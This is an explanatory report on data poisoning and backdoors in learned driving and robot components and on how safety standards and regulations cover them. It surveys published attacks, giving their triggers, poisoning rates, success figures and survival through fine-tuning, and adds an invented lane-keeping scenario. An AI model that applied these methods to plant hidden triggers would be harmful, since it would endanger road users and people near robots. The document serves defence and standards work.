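# How vehicle and robot safety standards treat poisoned and backdoored AI components

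## How learned vehicle and robot components are poisoned, and what standards can require

A learned component of a vehicle or robot gets its behaviour from training on data instead of from hand-written rules. Cars use learned components to find lane markings, read traffic signs and predict where other road users will go. Newer robots use them to turn a camera image and a plain-language instruction into arm movements. An attacker with access to the training data, the training process or a supplier can tamper with a learned component so that it behaves in ways ordinary tests do not reveal. Many safety standards, security standards and regulations apply to vehicles and robots. They differ in how far they cover poisoned components, and some are older than the attack itself.

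Learned components are hard to inspect. Dede, Hamon and colleagues explain in *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (2021), a report for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, that machine learning relies on implicit rules derived from the statistics of large datasets. An engineer can find the line that turns the wheel in a conventional steering program, but in a neural network the same instruction is spread over many numerical weights, so engineers depend much more on testing.

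*Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) divides a self-driving system into perception, planning and control. A network that marks lane boundaries in an image is part of perception. A network that turns observations into actions, such as a steering angle, is called a policy. Some recent systems blur the three stages by using one model to turn raw sensor data into driving commands. An attacker can target either a perception network or a policy.

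### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change what a model learns. Some poisoning makes the model worse at everything, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that ordinary performance metrics usually expose it. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a patch of pixels, a pair of sunglasses or a few words. In *TrapVLA*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) made a robot arm fumble its grasp by opening the instruction with the phrase "From the robot's perspective".

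Backdoors differ from adversarial examples, which exploit a weakness that an honestly trained model already has. Dede and colleagues describe a case in which black tape on a 35 mph sign led a Tesla to read 85, although nobody had tampered with the model's training. With a backdoor, the attacker picks the trigger in advance and trains the model to respond to it. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) say in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* that this makes backdoors hold up better than adversarial examples when viewpoint and lighting change.

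The mathematics is short. A model with weights $\theta$ computes an output $f_\theta(x)$ from an input $x$, and training adjusts $\theta$ to make a loss $\ell$, the measure of error, small on average. A backdoor adds a second term:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{clean}}}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x^*,y^*)\sim D_{\text{bad}}}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x^*),y^*)\big]$$

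$D_{\text{clean}}$ holds unpoisoned examples. $D_{\text{bad}}$ holds inputs $x^*$ that contain the trigger, each paired with the attacker's desired output $y^*$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. Liu and colleagues use this form as their baseline for a robot policy, with $\ell$ as the summed absolute difference between demonstrated and predicted actions. A low first term means good clean performance, which is performance when no trigger is present. A low second term tends to go with a high attack success rate, the share of triggered trials in which the model does what the attacker wanted. This share is easy to count for a classifier, but a steering angle or gripper position is continuous, so evaluators must first choose how close to the attacker's target counts as a success.

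An attacker who runs the training can choose $\lambda$ and redesign the second term. An attacker who only supplies data can do neither, so *BackdoorVLM* (2025) sets $\lambda=1$ and uses the same loss for both terms, which the developer unknowingly minimises. If every example counts equally, the average loss on poisoned examples has a weight of $N_b/N_c$ relative to the average loss on clean ones, where $N_b$ and $N_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. In one of the attacks in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) poisoned at most 100 of 3,626 training images, a weight of at most about 0.03.

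A small amount of poisoned data can be enough to plant a backdoor because triggered and clean inputs differ, so a flexible network can fit both with little conflict. The trigger is also a very reliable cue, since it comes with the attacker's output every time. NIST cites a result showing that, without assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature of the data. For example, a link between a striped post and steering left is the same sort of regularity as a link between a stop line and braking.

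Testing on held-out data estimates only the first term. If a trigger appeared by chance in one road image in a million, a test set of 2,782 images, as in the public dataset that Han and colleagues used, would have about a 0.3% chance of containing it. Even then, one bad prediction among thousands would barely change the average. Gao and colleagues conclude that test accuracy alone cannot distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one. In one experiment they review, involving a backdoored policy, the planted action came several steps after the trigger and continued once the trigger had gone, so even someone who noticed the odd behaviour would struggle to connect it with its cause.

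### Where an attacker can get in

Attackers can first poison a component when its training data is collected. Some public datasets depend on volunteers or on material from the web, and NIST warns that an attacker with limited money could control a fraction of the public data that developers train on. *Backdoor Learning* (2020) points out that such an attacker can change the dataset but not the model, the training schedule or the way the model runs afterwards. Changing the dataset can still be enough to plant a backdoor, and *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) describes robot backdoors that need only 1% poisoned data.

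The next stage is labelling, for which developers of automated driving commonly send images to outside annotation services. Han and colleagues assume the attacker is a malicious data vendor or annotator. In their simpler attack, the attacker draws the lane boundary in the wrong place on images that contain the trigger, which a careful reviewer might catch. Their subtler attack exploits the routine shrinking of images before training. The reviewer sees a correctly labelled right-hand bend, but after shrinking, the network receives a left-hand bend with the trigger in view, still labelled as right-hand. Checking labels against the original images is therefore not a complete defence.

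Many developers download pretrained weights, the numbers produced by someone else's training, and fine-tune them by training a little further on their own data. In *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), a survey of practitioners, 48.1% said they fine-tuned third-party models and only 24.3% used no third-party models. Dede and colleagues count such models as part of the car industry's supply chain. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes how an attacker can take a popular model, edit its weights without seeing the training data, and host the result again. Fine-tuning does not reliably remove such a backdoor, since some survive retraining of the last few layers on clean data. However, an attacker who does not know what task the model will later be used for may be able to cause errors but not choose which ones.

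Attackers can also poison a model through its training tools, which is a less obvious route. Machine-learning frameworks depend on third-party packages that are hard to audit, and an attacker who alters one of these packages needs no access to the training data or model design. Gao and colleagues think this route could reach the most victims. NIST mentions attacks on components as basic as the random number generator. A cloud service that trains models for customers has even more control, because it can change both the data and the training procedure.

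The carmaker may instead buy a finished model, possibly sealed inside a camera unit. A dishonest supplier, or one dishonest employee there, controls the model's entire development and can add a term to the training loss that rewards the model for evading known backdoor detectors. The carmaker may have no training data to examine.

When manufacturers send out updates after sale, an attacker could swap the model file on its way to the car. An attacker could also flip bits of the weights in the car's memory. No inspection before release would catch either attack. Digital signatures are a good defense against a swapped file because they provide model integrity, the assurance that a model is the one its developer released. They do not show that the developer trained the model on clean data, so a poisoned model can still have a valid signature.

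Finally, a manufacturer may retrain on recordings from its own fleet. The real-world poisoning incidents that NIST lists involved a Microsoft chatbot, Google's spam filter and a malware-scanning service, and in each one the attackers relied on the model learning from new inputs after release. A fleet seems open to a similar attack in principle. If the training label is whatever the human driver did, somebody could put up a marker and repeatedly swerve past it in a car that uploads its recordings. It is hard to tell from outside whether a manufacturer's filtering would remove those recordings.

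None of those incidents involved a vehicle or a robot. NIST considers poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs control over training, and in 2021 Dede and colleagues wrote that the known attacks on AI in automated vehicles were confined to theory and laboratories. The case for covering poisoning in standards is therefore based more on demonstrations and the number of openings for attackers than on any record of harm.

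### A lane-keeping model with a planted trigger

An invented example makes the documents easier to compare. A supplier downloads pretrained image-recognition weights from a public repository and fine-tunes them into a lane-keeping policy that maps camera images to steering angles. Without the supplier's knowledge, a few of the training images show a certain roadside marker, such as a short striped post, and have steering labels that point out of the lane. The finished model does well on the supplier's test images and the carmaker's test drives, none of which include the marker, so the carmaker signs the model and installs it.

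Months later, somebody puts such a post beside a fast road. At 90 km/h, a car heading three degrees off course moves sideways at about 1.3 metres per second. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres to spare on each side, so it crosses the line in roughly 0.6 seconds. No part has broken, the software runs as its programmers intended, and the model file matches its signature.

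The closest real counterpart is the attack by Han and colleagues, triggered by two traffic cones near the lane boundary, one upright and one lying down. Their models predicted lane boundaries, whereas the invented model steers directly.

### Safety, security and who has to comply

Safety engineering deals mainly with unintentional harm, and security engineering with intentional harm. Dede and colleagues make the same distinction between threats to AI, but note that both kinds rest on the same technical weaknesses. A backdoor does not fit neatly into either category, because someone plants it deliberately but the result can be a road accident.

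The difference also affects how risk is calculated. A safety engineer can reasonably give little weight to a situation that arises once in a million images, unless an attacker can make it arise on demand. The term "triggering condition" can also mislead. In ISO 21448 it means a condition of a driving scenario, such as low sun, that sets off hazardous behaviour, even if nobody has planted a backdoor.

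The documents also differ in whom they bind. ISO, a federation of national standards bodies, publishes voluntary standards. A standard gains force when a contract or law refers to it, and the customer, a hired assessor or an authority then checks compliance. A publicly available specification, such as ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is also voluntary, but it is approved under different criteria from a full standard and, despite its name, is not free to read.

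A forum known as WP.29 develops UN vehicle regulations under a 1958 treaty. The regulations bind the parties that apply them, and those parties require type approval, which means an authority must certify that a vehicle type meets the regulation before it goes on sale. The treaty has 62 parties, which accept one another's approvals, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The United States, Canada and China are not parties to it, but take part in a 1998 agreement that doesn't require members to accept one another's approvals.

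The newest of these texts, Regulation 185 on automated driving systems (systems that perform the whole driving task while engaged), is not yet law. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) reports that WP.29 voted for it on 24 June 2026, together with a parallel text under the 1998 agreement. The depositary notice of 30 July (United Nations, 2026) calls it a draft. It will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within the six-month objection period.

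An EU regulation applies directly to companies that sell in the EU. National authorities police the market, and for some products an independent body must examine the design before sale. Standards are voluntary, but a manufacturer that follows one the EU has officially listed is legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Guidance from bodies such as NIST and ENISA is not binding by itself.

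| Document | Date | Legal force | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second edition 2018 | Voluntary standard | Hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Voluntary standard | Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF): hazards from performance limits, with no fault present |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | December 2024 | Voluntary specification | AI in safety-related vehicle functions |
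| ISO/SAE 21434 | 2021 | Voluntary standard | Cybersecurity engineering for road vehicles |
| UN Regulation 155 | In force January 2021 | Binding where parties apply it, through type approval | Vehicle cybersecurity and the manufacturer's processes for managing it |
| UN Regulation 156 | In force January 2021 | Binding where parties apply it, through type approval | Software updates |
| UN Regulation 185 | Draft, notified 30 July 2026 | None until adoption | Automated driving systems |
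| UN Global Technical Regulation 26 | June 2026 | Through national rules of parties to the 1998 agreement | Automated driving systems |
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | 2025 editions | Voluntary standard | Industrial robots |
| ISO 13482 | First edition 2014 | Voluntary standard | Personal care and service robots |
| EU Machinery Regulation | 2023, applies from January 2027 | Binding EU law | Machinery, including robots |
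| EU AI Act | In force August 2024, duties start in stages | Binding EU law | AI systems, by level of risk |
| NIST AI 100-2 | March 2025 | Guidance | Attacks on machine learning and ways to reduce them |
| ENISA and Joint Research Centre report | 2021 | Guidance | Cybersecurity of AI in automated driving |

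## Published attacks on driving and robot models

Researchers have planted backdoors in traffic-sign detectors, lane detectors, driving models and robot policies. A requirement that covers poisoning would have to catch attacks like these. The results are hard to compare because some teams assume the attacker only supplies data, others assume the attacker runs the whole training process, and teams define a successful attack differently.

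### Traffic signs and lane markings

In *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), an early example, the attacker is a company that trains a model for a customer, so it can change both the data and the training procedure. The researchers took 8,612 images of US roads and added a sticker about the size of a Post-it note to the bottom of some of the signs. The sticker showed a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. The resulting detectors classified 90% to 94% of stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on ordinary signs was 87% to 90%, compared with 90% for a detector trained without the attack, so a customer who tested only on ordinary signs would have had little reason to reject them.

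The team also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office. When they photographed the sign, the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This was only one photograph, but it showed that the trigger could work as a physical object as well as an edit to an image file.

The researchers also examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular repository for sharing models, which hosted 39 models. Twenty-two listings had no hash, a digital fingerprint that lets users check a downloaded file, and one model's file did not match its published hash. None of the 24 comments on that model mentioned the mismatch.

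The lane-detection attack by Han and colleagues, which is triggered by two traffic cones, needs much less access. The attacker only supplies images and doesn't need to know which type of lane detector the developer will train. The team tested the attack on four types. A lane detector outputs lines instead of classes, so they measured the angle between the correct direction of travel and the predicted one. With only 20 poisoned images out of 3,626, about 0.6%, the average error on images with the cones was between 16° and 25°, depending on the detector, compared with about 1° to 3° for unpoisoned detectors on the same kind of image. Without the cones, the poisoned detectors were about as accurate as the unpoisoned ones. Increasing the number of poisoned images from 20 to 100 made fairly little difference.

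Han and colleagues also report a success rate of about 96% with less than 3% of the images poisoned. They prefer to measure the angle, because two attacks with the same success rate can send a car in very different directions. In the invented lane-keeping example, a three-degree error took the car over the line in about 0.6 seconds. A steering controller would have to smooth out most of a 20-degree error to keep the car in its lane any longer than that.

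The team then tried the attack on two vehicles, a Baidu Apollo car and a small unmanned ground vehicle. The ground vehicle misidentified a right-hand bend as a left-hand one, turned left and hit roadside trees. These were individual demonstrations, so they don't show how often the attack would work on a road.

A trigger that needs two cones in a set arrangement is fairly fragile. In *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) made lane detectors respond to mud spots of various shapes, on the road or on the lens, so that the attack would keep working as the viewpoint, weather and light changed. In digital and physical tests, it beat the success rates of earlier attacks by about 25% on average. Because mud is common, such a backdoor could also activate during ordinary test drives, which would give a manufacturer a better chance of finding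 it.

### Robot policies

Many of the attacks published since 2025 target vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a plain-language instruction into robot movements. Most of these experiments use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark whose tabletop tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate, fall into four main groups.

In *BadVLA* (2025), the attacker trains the model for a customer with limited computing resources. The attacker first alters the part of the model that processes images, so that a scene containing the trigger, such as a red mug, produces internal features very unlike those of the same scene without it. The attacker then freezes that part and trains the rest on clean demonstrations. When the mug appears, the rest of the model receives features unlike any in its training, and the arm starts normally, drifts off course and fails. A reviewer who searched the training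 demonstrations for harmful movements would find none.

In LIBERO, the poisoned models completed 93% to 100% of tasks without the trigger, and average attack success was between 96% and 98% for the three triggers tested. This attack success figure is not a simple share of trials. The formula is

$$\text{ASR}=\min\left(1,\ \Big(1-\frac{S_{\text{trigger}}}{H_{\text{trigger}}}\Big)\cdot\frac{S_{\text{clean}}}{H_{\text{clean}}}\right)$$

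where $S$ is the poisoned model's rate of completing tasks and $H$ is the honest model's rate, each with the trigger present or absent. The first factor grows as the trigger causes more failures. The second lowers the score of an attack that damages normal performance. Any failure counts in the attacker's favour, whether the arm freezes or hits somebody.

The formula can overstate an attack's strength when the unpoisoned model also performs poorly. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, used it for tests on a physical Franka arm. In one task, knocking over an object, the unpoisoned model succeeded in 45% of trials with the trigger and 46% without it, while the poisoned model succeeded in 8% and 44%. The formula gives $(1-8/45)\times 44/46$, or about 79%, although the trigger caused only about 37 more failures per hundred trials. The average across three tasks was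 79.8%. Without the trigger, the poisoned model succeeded 28.3% of the time and the unpoisoned model 29.3%, so poisoning did little damage to normal performance, but neither model was close to being ready for use.

Making a robot fail is easier than making it perform a specific action. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes an attack called GoBA in which the sight of a physical object redirects the robot to a goal the attacker chose. *AttackVLA* (2025) combines an object with a phrase in the instruction to trigger a long, planned sequence of movements, in simulation and on physical robots.

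*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* shows that an attack's measured success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. The attacker wants the robot to pick up the trigger object and put it on a plate, whatever the instruction was. With 1% of demonstrations poisoned, an earlier attack called GoBA made one model fail at its instructed tasks in 94.2% of trials on one group of tasks, but the robot completed the attacker's task in only 35.6%. The paper's newer method completed the attacker's task in 78.2% of trials on average, across four models and four groups of tasks. Without the trigger, the poisoned models' success rate on instructed tasks was 3.8 percentage points lower than that of unpoisoned models.

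The same team then used a physical arm, with 200 clean demonstrations and two poisoned ones for each of four tasks. With the trigger in view, the arm completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials and failed at its intended task in 72 of 80. Without the trigger, it succeeded in 60% of trials, compared with 62.5% for an unpoisoned model. The 72 failures may matter more for safety than the 46 completed attacks, since an arm that reaches for the wrong object can injure someone even if it then drops the object.

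The 1% figure assumes an attacker who has the model's weights and controls the fine-tuning. When the researchers let clean and poisoned demonstrations update the same weights, which is closer to what an unsuspecting developer would do, the attack's success rate on one group of tasks fell from 86.4% to 68.8%. When they kept their special training but used a trigger object not optimised for the model, it fell to 20.4%. A dishonest data supplier with no other access would probably succeed less often.

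Other attacks rely on data alone. In *State Backdoor* (2026), the attacker can change the fine-tuning data but knows nothing about the victim's model. The trigger is the arm's starting position, so a camera would not show any suspicious object. In *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026), after training on a small number of poisoned recordings, an arm that normally moves a Lego brick went to one fixed position whenever the instruction contained a certain word.

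It's unclear how well these attacks carry over from one model to another. Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, reproduced several of them on SmolVLA, a small robot model, using two datasets. With 20% of the demonstrations poisoned, State Backdoor succeeded in 86% of cases on one dataset and 74% on the other, while BadVLA succeeded in 38% and 82%. Another attack, SilentDrift, with 2% poisoned, did not work on either dataset. Syeda and Elmahallawy were presenting a rival attack, and their figures come from 100 recorded frames per test instead of complete robot runs. Still, their results are a reason to be cautious about near-perfect success rates reported only by an attack's inventors.

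Another limit is the reliance on simulated tests. A table in the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists GoBA, SilentDrift and DropVLA as tested only in the LIBERO simulation benchmark, and two other attacks as tested on physical robot arms too.

### Driving policies

Recent attacks on driving models use triggers that are harder to spot than a sticker. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), the trigger is the way other vehicles move. When the attackers drive along particular paths near the target car, its sensors pick up their changing positions and the poisoned policy does something unsafe. The researchers worked in simulation. On a real road, a test engineer would have no odd object to find, and a test would reveal the backdoor only if it included the right manoeuvre.

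*BadDreamer* (2026) attacks a world model, a network that predicts how the scene ahead of the car will change. A developer fine-tunes the world model on video, and a separate module uses its predictions to choose a path. The attacker can add a small fraction of poisoned video but cannot change the labels used to train the car's actions. When the trigger appears, the world model predicts a clear road, so the module that chooses the path takes no evasive action.

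This attack would be hard to detect by assessing one component at a time. The path-choosing module's training labels are correct, and it responds sensibly to the prediction it receives. The fault is in a different component, possibly from another supplier, whose developer mainly checked how well it predicted on clean video.

*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses graffiti and cross-lingual text as triggers to attack a vision-language model, which reasons about a driving scene in words as well as images. The paper notes that these models process sensor data and control logic together, whereas conventional driving systems keep risks in separate modules. It also describes deliberate backdoors in such driving models as largely unexplored. There is less evidence about attacks on driving models than on robot arms, where several teams have tested the same attacks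 on the same benchmark.

### Whether clean training removes a backdoor

Fine-tuning a purchased model on clean data can leave part of a backdoor in place. *BadNets* tested this by retraining the final layers of a poisoned US sign detector on clean Swedish signs. The new detector correctly classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% of those with the trigger. A detector without the backdoor lost less accuracy when a sticker was on the sign, falling from 72.7% to 70.2%. The surviving backdoor was much weaker than on US signs, where a trigger meant to cause random errors had cut accuracy to 1.3%. Strengthening the backdoor reduced accuracy on triggered Swedish signs to 45.1%, but it also reduced accuracy on clean signs to 68.3%, a drop that a careful customer might notice.

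Results conflict on how well backdoors in robot policies survive later fine-tuning. *BadVLA* reports attack success between 71% and 100% after its poisoned models were fine-tuned on new groups of tasks. Zhou and colleagues ran BadVLA and found that clean fine-tuning cut its average success to 31.7% in LIBERO, and they measured 36.6% on the physical arm. They argue that BadVLA depends on the attacker having some influence over the later fine-tuning. Each team had an interest in its own method looking good, so a test by a third team would be useful.

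Zhou and colleagues designed their attack, INFUSE, to survive fine-tuning. They found that fine-tuning changes the parts of a model that process images and language 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts most closely tied to the robot's body and movements. They put the backdoor in the stable parts, and the attack's average success rate in LIBERO was 95.3% after fine-tuning on clean data. The rate was 42.2% when they spread the backdoor across the whole model and 10.8% when they put it in the parts that change most. Fine-tuning may therefore remove a backdoor that wasn't designed to survive it, but buyers can't rely on that.

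*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* reports that 1,000 steps of clean fine-tuning lowered success at the attacker's task from 86.4% to 77.4%, and 5,000 steps lowered it to 73.4%. Success at the robot's normal tasks also fell over the 5,000 steps, from 95.2% to 90.2%, so some of the drop in attack success probably came from the robot getting worse at tasks in general.

Han and colleagues tried a related defense that deletes the least active neurons in a lane detector and then fine-tunes the rest. The backdoor still worked after they deleted a few neurons, and the detector got much worse on all images when they deleted many.

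| Experiment | Entry point | Share of data poisoned | Clean performance | Attack success | Test setting | After clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* | Outsourced training | Attacker's choice | 87–90% accuracy (honest model 90%) | 90–94% of stop signs misread | Dataset, one photographed sign | Partly survived |
| Han and colleagues | Data vendor or annotator | 0.6–2.8% | Close to honest models | About 96%; average error 16–26° | Dataset, two vehicles | Survived pruning with fine-tuning |
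| *BadVLA* | Outsourced training | Attacker's choice | 93–100% of tasks | 96–98%, counting any failure | Simulator | Disputed: 71–100% or 31.7% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Pretrained weights | Attacker's choice | 95.0% in simulator (honest 96.4%); 28.3% on arm (honest 29.3%) | 95.3% in simulator, 79.8% on arm, counting any failure | Simulator, physical arm | Survived; the success figures are from after fine-tuning |
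| *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* | Fine-tuning data and procedure | 1% | 3.8 points below honest models in simulator; 60% on arm (honest 62.5%) | 78.2% in simulator, 57.5% on arm, counting only the attacker's task | Simulator, physical arm | Fell from 86.4% to 73.4% in one test |

### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

Two results from outside robotics cast doubt on whether a larger clean dataset makes these attacks harder. Reports of the attacks suggest that it does, because they usually give the poisoned share as a percentage.

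In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The team included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They added poisoned documents to the training text to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough to plant the backdoor at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

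The attack's success in fine-tuning also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the team raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000. In one experiment, training on clean text after the poisoning slowly weakened a backdoor. The team did not test whether a backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

It's an open question whether robot policies behave the same way. Producing gibberish is a simple response, while an attack on a robot has to keep working over many movements as the scene changes. If the result carries over, limiting the percentage of unverified data would protect less as datasets grew.

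The second result is that adding clean data can make a backdoor stronger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found this in *Homeopathic Learning*, using two small language models and a small image classifier. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, none containing German, for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 similar lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. Fine-tuned on both sets, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never in the control prompts.

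The team saw a similar effect in a classifier of handwritten digits. The trigger was a white patch, and the poisoned images were patched digits from 0 to 4, labelled as 7. With 500 poisoned images, the classifier labelled 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7, although none of those digits had been poisoned. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%. The trigger almost always worked on the digits 0 to 4, with or without the clean images, so the clean data mainly helped the backdoor spread to other digits.

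Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned lists, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael) always occur together, so training can attribute the planted behaviour to either. Clean lists contain the task without the trigger or the behaviour, which leaves the trigger as the better explanation. In their simplified model, the fraction of the behaviour that the trigger brings out is

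$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L\approx0.03$. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises $L$ to about 0.76. If the clean examples are unrelated, $q$ is 0 and they don't change $L$. This is consistent with the German experiment, in which general instruction data did not bring out the backdoor.

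The effect has limits. With too few poisoned examples, the model did not learn the backdoor however much clean data the team added, and one of the language models learned it without any clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned examples. Whether the effect applies to a lane-keeping network would have to be tested. It does undermine the precaution of vetting a purchased dataset by training a trial model on it and looking for odd behaviour. The trial model might show none, and the developer could then complete the attack by mixing in its own clean recordings.

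### Real incidents

Neither NIST nor Dede and colleagues recorded a real attack of this kind on a vehicle or robot. Both published before BadVLA and the later attacks on robot policies, so their documents would not include any incident since then.

The physical experiments took place under the researchers' control. The *BadNets* team made sure no cars were nearby when they photographed their stop sign, and they removed the note afterwards. Han and colleagues used a parking area and an ordinary stretch of road. None of the experiments involved a production car or a robot at work in a factory or home.

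A real attack might also be hard to recognise. If somebody removed the striped post after a crash, investigators could rerun the lane-keeping model on the same road and see it steer correctly. They could easily mistake the crash for an ordinary perception error unless the car had kept its camera images and somebody thought to check them for a trigger.

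## ISO 26262 and ISO 21448: faults, performance limits and testing

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 set out how carmakers should find and reduce hazards in a vehicle's electronics and software. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers those that arise when a system has no fault but can't handle some situations on the road.

### Malfunctions

Under ISO 26262 (*Road vehicles — Functional safety*, 2018), a malfunction can come from a random hardware failure, such as a worn-out memory chip, or a systematic failure, such as a programming mistake. The manufacturer first lists the ways a function could hurt somebody. It then gives each hazard an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with the strictest requirements at D.

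*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety methods behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In the paper's lane-keeping example, a driver cannot control an extreme steering movement even with both hands firmly on the wheel, so that hazard gets ASIL D. A limiter addresses the hazard by capping the steering force, and it needs no cameras or neural networks. A driver can probably correct a moderate steering error, so ISO 26262 usually leaves such errors to ordinary quality management.

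Under ISO 26262, engineers assume that the specified function is safe and look only for departures from it. Werling and colleagues point out that if nobody has specified that a car should slow down for potholes, the analysis won't cover potholes. The part of the standard on safety management (ISO, 2018) also excludes "nominal performance", which is how well a system works when nothing has gone wrong.

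ISO 26262 expects engineers to resolve each error they identify. Werling and colleagues consider this unsuitable for a learned component that will always make some errors. Suppose the specification requires a car to detect every pedestrian within 50 metres and judge the distance to within one metre. No current perception system always manages this, so enough testing will always turn up violations.

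In *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2020) tried to fit machine learning into the standard anyway. They matched tasks such as setting dataset requirements to documents the standard already calls for, using a lane detector to illustrate. They left out networks that steer directly from raw sensor data, including the kind of lane-keeping model in the invented example. They also assigned deliberate harm to ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard.

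A backdoor could be classed as a systematic fault, since a car that steers out of its lane is departing from its specification. This wouldn't help much, because engineers looking for accidental mistakes can easily miss behaviour that somebody has hidden on purpose. ISO 26262 also has a category called calibration data, meaning parameter values that engineers load after building the software, and a network's weights seem to fit it. Managing the weights as calibration data would help a carmaker track which version is in which car, but wouldn't show whether the training data had been poisoned.

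According to Automotive IQ's *Keeping up with design*, the second edition requires effective communication channels between safety engineers and related disciplines, mainly with cybersecurity in mind. An informative annex gives guidance on how the two groups might work together but adds no requirements. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) describes the standard as covering only the interface between safety and cybersecurity. A safety engineer who suspected poisoning would therefore have a way to report it, but nothing in this interface requires anyone to look for it. The standard is being revised, and ISS, Serbia's standards institute, lists a working draft of the first part whose comment period closed on 3 March 2026.

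### Performance limits and foreseeable misuse

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards caused by functional insufficiencies of two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in the designers' requirements, such as an uncommon road sign that nobody included. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a camera's range. Either kind leads to hazardous behaviour only when a triggering condition exposes it. In one of the standard's examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway.

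The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while using a system that needs constant supervision. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) considers the standard's approach well suited to trained models, because their weaknesses often stay hidden until a particular input reveals them.

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developer knows about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The examples here are for a lane-keeping system.

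| Area | Known to the developer | Hazardous | Lane-keeping example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Fresh markings on a dry, bright day |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Low sun that hides the markings |
| 3 | No | Yes | An old, half-erased line that the model follows off the road |
| 4 | No | No | An unusual billboard that has no effect on steering |

Developers aim to move scenarios out of the two hazardous areas. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) describes how they first identify an unknown hazard, which moves it from area 3 to area 2, and then fix or reduce it, which moves it to area 1.

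*STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) describes the procedure. Developers first specify the system and the conditions it should work in. They identify hazardous behaviours, judge how severe and controllable each one is, and set an acceptance criterion for how much risk is tolerable. Next they look for the insufficiencies and triggering conditions that could cause each behaviour, and estimate how likely they are. If the risk is acceptable, they test the known hazardous scenarios and then explore for unknown ones. If the risk is too high at any stage, they modify the system and return to the specification.

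The tests need a validation target, a measurable result that supports the claim that the system meets the acceptance criterion. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) gives the example of automatic emergency braking. Developers use field data to estimate how often rear-end collisions happen without the system. The system must cause hazardous events less often than that, and developers use this limit to calculate how many kilometres of data to collect.

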